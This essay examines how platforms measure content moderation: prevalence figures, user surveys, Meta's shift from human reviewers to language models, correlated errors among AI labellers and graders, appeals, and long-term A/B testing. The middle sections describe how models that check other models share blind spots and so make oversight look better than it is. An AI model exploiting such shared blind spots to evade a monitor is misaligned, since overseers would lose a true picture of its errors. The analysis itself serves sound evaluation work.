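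For now, outsiders mostly have counts of complaints. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 18 to about 110. Wrongful bans may well have become more common, but the count would also rise if more people heard of the group or if it searched harder for cases. Some of the bans may have been correct. Most importantly, calculating an error rate requires the total number of bans. If Meta banned a million accounts in those six months (an illustrative figure), 657 would be less than 0.07% of them, but the true number of wrongful bans could be many times larger, because most victims have probably never heard of Repro Uncensored. Estimating the rate would require reviewing a random sample of all banned accounts, which Meta could do but outsiders can't.

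### Asking users directly

Surveys reach people who would never file a report. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, including bullying, unwanted nudity and hate. It asked each person about five of these, chosen at random, and offered three answers: yes, in the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; and no. Anyone who reported recent experiences then answered further questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it. The survey's slides became public in 2024 as a court exhibit.

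Bejar was working with Instagram's well-being team as a consultant at the time. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to argue that reports grossly understated the problem. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports got the content removed. In a group of a million users, that means:

- 510,000 people with a bad experience
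- 5,100 who report it
- 102 who get the content removed

The 51% is less alarming than it sounds because the survey's list of bad experiences included too many ads, too many political posts and the app crashing. Even among users who weren't creators, 25.7% had felt in the past week that too few people saw what they shared. Users can't report a crash as a rule-breaking post, so the 1% may also understate their willingness to report harmful content. But each person answered only five of the 22 questions, and presumably more than 51% would have said yes to at least one if asked them all.

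The figures for young teenagers are more worrying, but they were also revised. The first analysis found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Instagram's researchers later lowered this to 13%, which Bejar called "still a shocking number". The same revision probably affected other results. Bejar's testimony gives an initial figure of 21.8% for targets of bullying, while the slides give 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls. I trust the slides more than the email here, but would not put much weight on the exact percentages in either.

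### Why surveys and prevalence disagree

Meta's published prevalence figures are usually a fraction of 1%, while the survey's figures are often above 10%. Much of this gap arises because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey counts people over a week. Suppose, for illustration, that each user sees 1,400 posts a week and 0.05% of views are of violating posts. Users then see an average of 0.7 violating posts a week. If these are spread among users at random, about half of all users see at least one each week, and Meta's reported prevalence of 0.05% would still be correct.

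The survey also covers private messages, which Meta leaves out of its prevalence samples. Respondents said that 68.6% of unwanted sexual advances happened there, so even a perfect prevalence estimate would miss most of them.

Many bad experiences also break no rule. In the email to executives, Bejar described how his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and somebody replied "Get back to the kitchen". *A Meta engineer saw his own child face harassment on Instagram*, an Associated Press story republished by the Canadian privacy group FIPA, quotes his view that the comment was "far from being policy violating", though it upset her deeply. He didn't think more reporting or more reviewers would solve this.

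Surveys also have errors. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable. People may misremember last month's experience as last week's, and they interpret questions broadly. One survey question covered violent or disturbing images "that bothered you", which could include a news photograph that Meta deliberately allows. The survey's definition of bullying included being left out.

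Some errors might make the survey's figures too low. Instagram asked respondents their age at the end, and only 67.5% got that far. Those who had reported a bad experience had to answer more questions first, so they may have been more likely to give up. If so, the results for teenagers leave out some of the people with the most to report.

In a case about harm to young users, New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concludes that Meta's published prevalence reports don't adequately disclose the risks to those users. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, had testified that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are. This somewhat understates what prevalence measures, because a random sample can find violations that the classifiers missed. But reviewers label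 the sample according to Meta's rules, so the figures don't measure how likely a teenager is to receive a sexual message or feel worse about her body.

### How quickly a survey could find a fault

Surveys can detect harms that no rule covers, but Instagram's survey was too slow to catch a brief moderation failure. It began on 30 June 2021, and researchers finished cleaning the data on 6 September. They planned the next survey for December. The surge of violent videos on Reels in 2025 would have begun and ended between two such surveys. A platform could instead survey a few users every day, but it would need weeks to collect enough answers.

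Instagram designed its survey to detect a difference of one percentage point between two groups of users. If 10% of people have a given experience, detecting that difference takes about 14,000 answers per group by the usual conventions. Because each person answers only five of the 22 questions, Instagram would need about 62,000 respondents per group. If 1% of them spoke a particular language, those speakers would give about 140 answers on each issue. The rate among them would have to rise from 10% to about 22% between one survey and the next for researchers to reliably detect the change. Surveys are therefore limited for small groups in much the same way as prevalence estimates.

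Instagram surveyed users of the normal app and a holdout group that it had kept on an older version without its recent safety changes. Users of the normal app were less likely to say they had seen disturbing violence, but more likely to have concerns about how Instagram used their data. Because both groups answered in the same weeks, a change in the news couldn't easily explain the difference.

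## When AI moderates and AI also checks the result

Besides users, platforms' paid reviewers are the people most likely to notice a fault in the feed. Meta is replacing many of its reviewers with language models and has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that check the feed make the same mistakes as the models that moderate it, those mistakes may not show up in the company's own figures.

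### What reviewers contribute besides decisions

A reviewer who removes a post also produces a reference label, which engineers can use to train the next model or test the current one. Meta's moderation models learned from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Old decisions become less useful as slang and rules change, and a platform with fewer reviewers has fewer new decisions to replace them. Engineers can train on an older model's labels instead, but the new model may repeat the older one's mistakes.

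Human reviewers also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Someone checking posts for hate speech may see the same phone number under twenty unrelated photographs and mention it to a colleague. A language model set up to return a label and a reason won't do this. Engineers could ask it to describe anything odd, and it could compare far more posts than a person could, but somebody would have to read the descriptions.

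Automated systems can also lack the local knowledge needed to understand a post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. Its text joked about curtains that hang themselves and about "spring cleaning". The picture and wordplay together amounted to a call for transgender people to die, which Meta's automated systems missed. In another case, a classifier removed a post about breast cancer symptoms even though the image had the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" at the top. Meta improved its software, and over 30 days in early 2023 the new version sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old one would have removed.

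A current language model could probably read the Portuguese words easily. Human reviewers aren't available everywhere. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, at the staffing levels platforms reported, moderation could meaningfully reduce people's exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but that content in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese was effectively unmoderated.

### Meta's figures and its employees' warnings

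In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation and rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture, which supply many of its reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. For some types of content, Meta wanted the share to exceed 90% by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

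Meta (2026) had already published early results in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third helped cut user reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

Employees who spoke to the Financial Times were less positive. They said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputed. In November, others told The Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). They said the systems often misunderstood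 context, especially in languages other than English, and that each failure affected more users because software acts much faster than people.

The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates, and they have reason to dislike the AI because their colleagues are losing their jobs to it. But they can see individual mistakes, and Meta's averages can't show whether those mistakes are concentrated in particular groups.

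The speed of AI moderation could make its failures either easier or harder to detect. A human reviewer who misunderstands a phrase makes mistakes only in his own queue, while a model that misunderstands it makes the same mistake on every post that contains it. That does more damage, but thousands of identical wrongful removals are also easier to notice than thousands of unrelated ones. Repetition doesn't make missed violations easier to notice in the same way, because nobody appeals against them.

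### What an average of 13% can hide

Suppose reviewers and a language model each make 100,000 decisions, and the reviewers get 10% wrong in every language (illustrative figures):

| | Decisions | Reviewers' errors | Model's errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 90,000 | 9,000 | 6,750 | −25% |
| Small languages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,950 | +95% |
| All languages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

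The model could make 13% fewer errors overall even if its errors in small languages nearly doubled. Meta hasn't published a breakdown that would rule this out. The Oversight Board had warned companies against judging models by combined tests that give English too much weight.

It is also unclear whose labels counted as correct. Meta says in its account of the rollout that it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", which is a sensible standard. But those reviewers may not speak the language of the post. Models trained on Meta's past decisions could also repeat the reviewers' habitual mistakes, and a test against the same reviewers would count those mistakes as correct.

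The tests may also have been run on a model that Meta no longer uses. Meta had been moderating with Google's Gemini, but The Decoder reports that the company recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta hasn't said publicly which model made 13% fewer errors.

The early results have similar gaps. The 5,000 scam attempts show that the system found something people had missed, but nobody can calculate its recall without the total number of attempts. The system may have caught twice as much solicitation as the review teams because it has better judgement, or just because it can look at far more posts. The fall in impersonation reports is more persuasive because the reports come from users rather than another model, although reports can fall for other reasons.

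### How shared blind spots make a platform look safer

Suppose that without any enforcement a sample of users would see 100 violating views, and that enforcement prevents 80 of them. The platform then uses a second model to label what users saw. This table compares an independent labeller that recognises 90% of violations with one that shares the enforcement model's weaknesses (all figures are illustrative):

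| | Independent labeller | Labeller with shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Violating views that got through | 20 | 20 |
| Violating views the labeller finds | 18 | 6 |
| Share that enforcement appears to stop | 80 of 98 (82%) | 80 of 86 (93%) |
| Labeller's recall on all 100 | 90% | 86% |

The platform looks three times as safe with the second labeller, although users saw the same posts. The last row assumes that the second labeller recognises all 80 violations that enforcement stopped. Its overall recall is then only four points lower than the independent labeller's, so the two would look about equally good in an ordinary accuracy test. To see the difference, engineers have to test the second labeller on the violations that enforcement missed, where its recall is 30%.

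The measured trend can also be wrong. If a new code word adds ten violating views that neither model detects, the true number rises from 20 to 30, but the second labeller still finds six. The independent labeller would find about 27.

Pinterest reduces this problem by using its enforcement classifiers only to choose the sample, which a separate language model then labels. Meta hasn't said whether the AI that helps it measure prevalence is separate from the models that remove posts.

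### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have found strong correlations between the errors of different language models, though mostly outside moderation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models using exam questions and a test of matching CVs to jobs. On one set of exam questions with four possible answers, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

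Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so it overestimates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Using a grader from another company may not solve this, because Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that graders favour any model whose errors resemble their own. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

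In moderation, the answer is often just yes or no, so two models that are both wrong about a post necessarily agree. What matters then is how often they are wrong about the same posts. If their errors are correlated, a panel of models provides less evidence than its size suggests:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so the panel counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models counted as only 3.5 independent votes, even when they all agreed.

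Checking with a model from a different family (one built by another developer or on another base model) helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the same formula, two models count as 1.3 independent votes if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they come from different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

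These studies used exam questions, CVs, product listings and comparisons of chatbot answers, so the correlations could be higher or lower for posts that break platform rules. One mistake that models could share is confusing offensive language with hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but did not attack a protected group. A second model that also gives high hate scores to swearing would confirm many of the first model's wrong decisions.

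### Languages with few native-speaker tests

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could be a great improvement for people whose languages had no moderation, but a system can process a language without being accurate in it. Someone who speaks both English and a smaller language may count towards the 98% even if the system doesn't cover the language they post in.

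*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on language gaps, notes that multilingual models learn from far more English than any other language. Different companies' models are therefore likely to be weak in many of the same languages, so using one to check another won't necessarily help. Native speakers have built hate speech tests for some of these languages, including AfriHate, which covers fifteen African languages, and models' performance on it varied greatly by language. Many people also mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script, but most safety tests don't include such posts.

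Translating everything into English first doesn't solve the problem. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested this on hateful memes and found that translation removed context the models needed and made detection worse in models of every size. But Tonneau and colleagues found that detection worked better in several other European languages than in English, so a platform can't assume that results get steadily worse the more a language differs from English.

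### Why AI checking could still find more failures

The best argument for AI labels is that without them there would often be no labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the majority vote of three people with a language model made labelling over 30 times cheaper and ten times faster. That makes daily measurement affordable. If a fault begins halfway between two quarterly studies, it goes unnoticed for about six weeks, however good the human labels are. Daily measurement could reveal it within days.

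Cheap labels can also make up for some inaccuracy. Suppose people recognise 90% of violations and a model only 60%, but the same budget buys 30 times as many labels from the model. The model finds 20 times as many violations, so the margin of error is about 4.5 times narrower (ignoring false positives). The model is clearly better at detecting a fault that increases violations of a familiar kind. But buying more labels won't help with a kind of violation the model never recognises.

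Language models also make it cheap to relabel old samples when a rule or a labelling procedure changes. Tian and colleagues point out that engineers can correct a model by changing its prompt in seconds, while retraining a worldwide workforce is slow and costly. A platform can also use models to measure content in languages for which it has never employed enough reviewers. Even a mediocre labeller could detect a sudden surge of scams in such a language, though low figures from it would not prove that the language has no problem.

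The argument is therefore strongest for sudden faults involving violations that models already recognise, and weakest for blind spots and for new behaviour that looks harmless to all the models.

### Checking the checker

Agreement between labellers can't reveal an error they all make. Tian and colleagues therefore measure correctness separately, by comparing the labels with those in a "golden set" of posts that specialists in Pinterest's rules have labelled. If labellers agree with one another but not with the specialists, they have probably all misunderstood the rule in the same way.

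The set is small because specialists' time is expensive. To use that time well, the system prioritises new posts that a model estimates are least likely to resemble those already in the set. Candidates come from user reports as well as from the random samples used to measure prevalence, so posts that the classifiers missed can also enter the set.

Tian and colleagues used a golden set of adult content to compare people and language models. One of their measures is informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The table gives differences from a single non-specialist reviewer, in percentage points:

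| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |

Every language model in the study scored lower than the single reviewer on informedness, though most found more violations. Newer models may do better, and Pinterest's working systems combine several models, so none of these rows shows how its actual labeller performs. The golden set also contains many difficult posts, and about half its posts are violations, so false positive rates on ordinary posts should be much lower.

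The choice of measure matters because a labeller can have nearly the same overall score as a person while making quite different mistakes. In their paper on prevalence, Dobi and colleagues reported that Pinterest's labeller came within about 3.2% of human accuracy and within 0.5% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Those two differences match GPT-4.1's in the golden-set comparison, where its false positive rate was 20 points higher than the reviewer's.

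After launch, Pinterest tests the labeller on the newest posts in the golden set, where a drop in performance suggests that content has changed. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where a different result suggests a technical fault. A platform that switches models, as Meta reportedly did, needs to repeat all its tests because results for the old model don't apply to the new one.

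Golden sets still contain only the posts somebody chose to include, so people also need to label random posts. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views are violating, and the labeller with shared weaknesses recognises six and calls the other 14 harmless. If people check 1,000 random views a day and recognise every violation, they will find about ten violations a week that the labeller missed. With the independent labeller, they would find one or two. At 30 seconds a view, the checking takes about eight hours a day, or one full-time job for one rule, which is cheap for a company of Meta's size.

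But for a language that accounts for 1% of views, the same 1,000 daily checks include only ten relevant views, and finding ten misses would take nearly two years. To find them in a week, the platform would need someone who reads that language to check 1,000 views in it every day. That means one job per rule per language, or 500 jobs for ten rules in 50 languages. A platform could rotate through the languages with fewer people, but failures would go unnoticed for longer in the languages not being checked.

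### When a model reviews the appeal

Appeals are one of the few ways a platform gets corrected labels for posts it wrongly removed. Human reviewers have usually handled appeals, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Technology (2026). Meta trained its language models partly on those decisions, according to heise online.

If a model also decides the appeal, it may repeat the original mistake. Suppose 180 authors appeal against wrongful removals and the model repeats 80% of its errors. Only 36 authors get their posts back, and the platform records the other 144 removals as correct after a second review. If engineers use those decisions for training, the next model will be more likely to make the same mistakes.

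Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but not on appeals about single posts. Employees told The Guardian that reaching anyone who can reverse a decision has become much harder. Repro Uncensored's records give a rough idea of what users experience. The group logged 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, so press reports that attributed all 657 to Meta overstated the rise. Across all platforms, 296 of the incidents involved a reported appeal. The group could document a reply in only 98 of these, and it doesn't know whether a person wrote any of the replies.

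## Measuring effects that take months or years

Prevalence estimates, user reports and appeals describe the feed as it is now. Platforms run randomised experiments, usually called A/B tests, to learn how a particular change affects people. Software randomly assigns perhaps 1% of users to the new version and another 1% to the old one. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

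*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about such tests. A large platform runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 of them a year. Most last two weeks or less, which is long enough to see whether people click more but often too short to reveal harm that develops slowly.

### Why slow harm passes the test

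Suppose a ranking change increases the number of upsetting posts people see by a further 0.05% every week (all the figures in this part are illustrative). The increase is 0.1% after two weeks and 2.6% after a year. If the standard deviation between users equals the average, reliably detecting the 2.6% increase takes about 23,000 users in each group. Detecting the 0.1% increase takes about 16 million in each group, which is more than a platform can spare for each of its thousands of tests.

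Real effects often level off rather than growing steadily, but this takes longer than two weeks. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a two-week test would measure just over a quarter of the eventual effect.

A test can also miss harm that spreads between users. Suppose the new version leads each person who has it to forward ten extra misleading posts a week to random users. If 1% of users have the new version, everyone on the platform receives an average of 0.1 extra posts a week, whichever version they have. The test therefore finds no difference in what the two groups receive, even though everyone will receive an average of ten extra posts a week after launch.

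Authors hardly react to a test either. If the new ranking gives angry posts 50% more views, an author who writes angrier posts gains only 0.5% more views while 1% of users have the new ranking. After launch the gain is 50%, and authors have a good reason to change what they write.

Finally, the people a change harms most may leave the platform. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 users with the old version have bad experiences, compared with 1,500 of the 10,000 with the new one, and 600 of those 1,500 quit. A survey of the remaining users would find bad experiences among 10% of the old group and 9.6% of the new one, so the harmful version would look slightly better. Counting how many people left each group would expose this, and the platform could also try to survey them by email. People who quit before the test began are harder to study, because they were never in either group.

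### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook began rebuilding its ranking of posts on 11 January 2018, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). The company's stated aim was to favour friends and family, but it also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

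Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) by giving a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Repeated surveys find that many users think their feeds have got worse |
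| August 2018 | Tests show that the change has slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased daily use |
| Autumn 2018 | Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, tells Facebook that divisive posts are doing best |
| April 2019 | Researchers report that political parties have become more negative; a data scientist proposes limiting posts that travel through long chains of reshares |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stops boosting civic and health posts for their likely success further down the reshare chain |
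| April 2020 | An internal memo records that Mark Zuckerberg won't extend this fix if it materially reduces MSI |
| August 2021 | Facebook announces wider tests that give less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts |
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal publishes the documents |

Staff therefore saw signs of trouble within about six months, but the first partial fix in the table took more than two years. The public learned of the internal findings after 44 months.

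One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. A short test before launch could hardly have predicted that. Even the August tests could easily have missed it, because users on the old ranking would have seen posts from the same authors, who had already begun to adapt to the new one.

The evidence has weaknesses. Peretti's company was losing traffic, and the parties were explaining their own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count started after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. The complaints are more convincing together because parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar ones.

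Facebook's researchers had claimed that a ranking change rewarded outrage and so made divisions worse. The company told Fox Business that the change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). That is surely true, but it doesn't contradict the researchers' narrower claim.

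### Keeping some users on the old version

The most direct way to measure slow effects is to run a longer test, keeping a random holdout group on the old version for six months or more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams often use holdouts to measure their progress over 6–12 months.

Short and long tests usually show effects in the same direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had reversed. But these comparisons concern business outcomes, such as whether people keep using a service. They also include few very harmful changes, because teams stop a test early when the results look terrible.

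Content quality, which moderation affects, is one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout", a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that reduce the reach of low-quality posts. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" videos cut viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months viewing time had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group. If the platforms had relied on the short-term results, Facebook would have weakened moderation and YouTube would have dropped an improvement.

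Holdouts can capture slow effects, but if a platform keeps updating the new version, the comparison measures the combined effect of many changes, and engineers may not be able to tell which one caused harm. Spillover can still distort the comparison, because holdout users see posts from friends who have the new version and from authors who have adapted to it. Holdouts are also ethically awkward, since some users have to go without a protection that the company believes in.

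Meta limits the risk of testing enforcement by delaying action on only a small sample of violating posts. According to its *Integrity holdouts*, the delay lasts up to seven days and never applies to severe violations such as child exploitation. This lets Meta measure how far such posts would have spread had it not acted, but seven days is too short to measure how months of exposure affect a person.

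### Separating learning from novelty

An effect may change during a test because the novelty is wearing off or because users are learning. People may click on a new button for a week just because it is new. The effect of misleading headlines may instead grow, as someone who keeps seeing them gradually learns to ignore all headlines.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed a way of measuring this at Google, where they wanted to know whether bad ads taught people to ignore ads. The method works in three steps:

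1. Check that two random groups behave alike on the same version.
2. Give them different versions for weeks or months.
3. Put both groups back on the same version and compare them again.

Both groups see the same thing in the last step, so any difference between them must come from what people learned earlier. If the group that saw more ads now clicks 2% less often (an illustrative figure), its users have learned to ignore the ads. The method assumes that people don't unlearn the habit before it is measured, and that the two groups haven't lost different kinds of users.

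Google found that the effect of showing more ads rose steeply and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. On phones, though, the learned effect was still growing after many weeks. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, estimates learning from an ordinary test, without the special design. This method is more practical, but a holiday that affects the two groups differently could look like learning.

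### Predicting the long run from early signs

Waiting a year before every launch would be impractical, so companies try to predict long-term effects from short-term ones. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combined several surrogates into a "surrogate index":

1. In old data, find users whose long-term outcome is known, and fit a model that predicts it from their first few weeks of behaviour.
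2. Run a short test of the new feature.
3. Use the model to predict each test user's long-term outcome.
4. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions. First, assignment to the groups must be as good as random. Second, the early measurements must capture every way the change affects the long-term outcome, so that once you know those measurements and a user's characteristics, knowing the user's group tells you nothing more about that outcome. Third, early behaviour must predict the long-term outcome in the same way for test users as it did in the old data.

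Short-term surrogates can predict long-term effects very well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that Netflix would gain more from running many short tests than it would lose in reliability. Simple surrogates often do as well as elaborate ones. Sigerson and colleagues found that it is hard to improve on the short-term version of the outcome itself, such as daily use in the first week as a predictor of daily use six months later.

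But a surrogate can also mispredict the direction of a long-term effect, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes. Suppose a change leads the 90% of users who are loyal to spend five more minutes a day on the app, and the 10% who are close to leaving to spend five fewer. Average use rises by four minutes. The loyal users would have stayed anyway, but the share of the others who stay falls from 60% to 50%, so the platform loses an extra 1% of all its users. A model that has learned that heavier users stay longer would predict from the rise in average use that more users would stay.

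Surrogates also fail when people start trying to raise them directly. One of the experts described a company that finds a link between activity on day seven and activity on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise, but the link may no longer hold. Facebook's points system had a similar weakness. Comments may have been a reasonable sign of meaningful conversation until the ranking rewarded them and people posting learned that anger produced them.

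A short test can't show that the surrogate has stopped tracking the outcome. Only a long experiment can, so Sigerson and colleagues advise platforms to run at least a few. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, predictions from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The method is also harder to apply to moderation, because the first step requires past data on the long-term outcome. A company that has never measured whether its users become more anxious or more hostile can't train a model to predict it.

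### Testing whole groups

A platform can measure spillover by randomising groups of people instead of individuals. It divides users into groups whose members mostly interact with one another, such as towns or clusters of friends, gives the new version to everyone in half of the groups, and compares the average outcomes in the two halves. Forwarded posts then mostly reach people with the same version as the sender, and local authors face nearly the same incentive as they would if everyone had the new version.

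Comparing whole groups gives less precise estimates, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. The formula used earlier for panels of AI models with correlated errors also applies to each group of users. With 10 million users in 100 groups of 100,000, even a similarity of 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) makes the sample only as informative as about 99,000 independent users. The method also assumes that little crosses the boundaries between groups. That may be reasonable for a local buy-and-sell page, but not for a national newspaper, which writes the same headlines for every town.

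Companies sometimes change the feed for entire countries. Facebook had already changed its boost for reshares in Ethiopia and Myanmar when Zuckerberg discussed extending the fix in 2020. Comparing such countries with others would show the effect of a full launch, including spillover, but Facebook presumably didn't choose them at random, and a war or an election could easily obscure the effect.

### Pinterest's proxy for prevalence

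A long test that counts only clicks is of little use for moderation. Pinterest also wants to measure how each experiment affects the share of views going to particular kinds of content, without labelling separate samples for each experiment. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper proxy that has been running since January 2026.

The system sorts items into ranges by classifier score and uses the labelled sample from Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates to work out what share of views in each range really belongs to the category. For each experimental group, it then only has to count how many views fall in each range:

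prevalence in the group = sum over score ranges of (share of the group's views × share that really belongs to the category)

Here is an illustrative example:

| Score range | Share that really belongs | Views in old version | Views in new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 95% | 96% |
| Medium | 30% | 4% | 3.4% |
| High | 80% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Estimated prevalence | | 2.95% | 2.46% |

The proxy needs no extra labels, so Pinterest can run it daily on about 250 groups in about 100 experiments, including its company-wide holdout. This lets Pinterest track prevalence over months as well as in short tests.

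Pinterest has checked the proxy about 300 times against direct labelling by language models. The proxy's 95% interval contained the directly labelled estimate in 92% of the checks, and the two intervals overlapped in 96%. These are good results, though overlap is a lenient standard. The checks can't detect mistakes in the labels, because the proxy is trained on labels from the same models.

The proxy may be less reliable about the size of a change. One experiment filtered out two categories of content:

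| | Fall according to direct labelling | Fall according to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 0.70 points | 1.03 points |
| Second category | 0.31 points | 0.49 points |

If the direct labels are right, the proxy overstated both falls by about half. Some of this could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues write that all the proxy's estimates were within the intervals from direct labelling, but one was just outside (0.87%, against an interval of 0.91% to 1.11%).

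The proxy's main advantage is sensitivity. In another experiment, a single round of direct labelling put prevalence at 3.83% in one group and 3.67% in the other, a difference that could have been luck. The proxy showed a fall of about 4% that recurred from day to day. Pinterest tests such runs by counting the days on which the difference is positive or negative. If there were no effect and the days were independent, all ten days out of ten would go in the same direction in about one in 500 experiments. But the days aren't fully independent, because each group has the same users throughout, so a chance difference between the groups could persist. Pinterest tried the method on one experiment that should have had no effect, and it found none.

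The proxy also assumes that a score means the same thing everywhere. Xu and colleagues say this holds fairly well across countries but not across subjects. For example, an art image may be more likely to be AI-generated than a home decoration image with the same score. The assumption would also fail if a ranking change promoted a new kind of scam that the classifier scores as harmless. The proxy would count views of the scam at the low rate for harmless-looking items, and the change would look safe in the experiment.

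### The 2020 election experiments

Outside researchers can rarely run experiments inside a platform, but Meta let academics do so on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In the best-known study, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. Users spent less time on the apps and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

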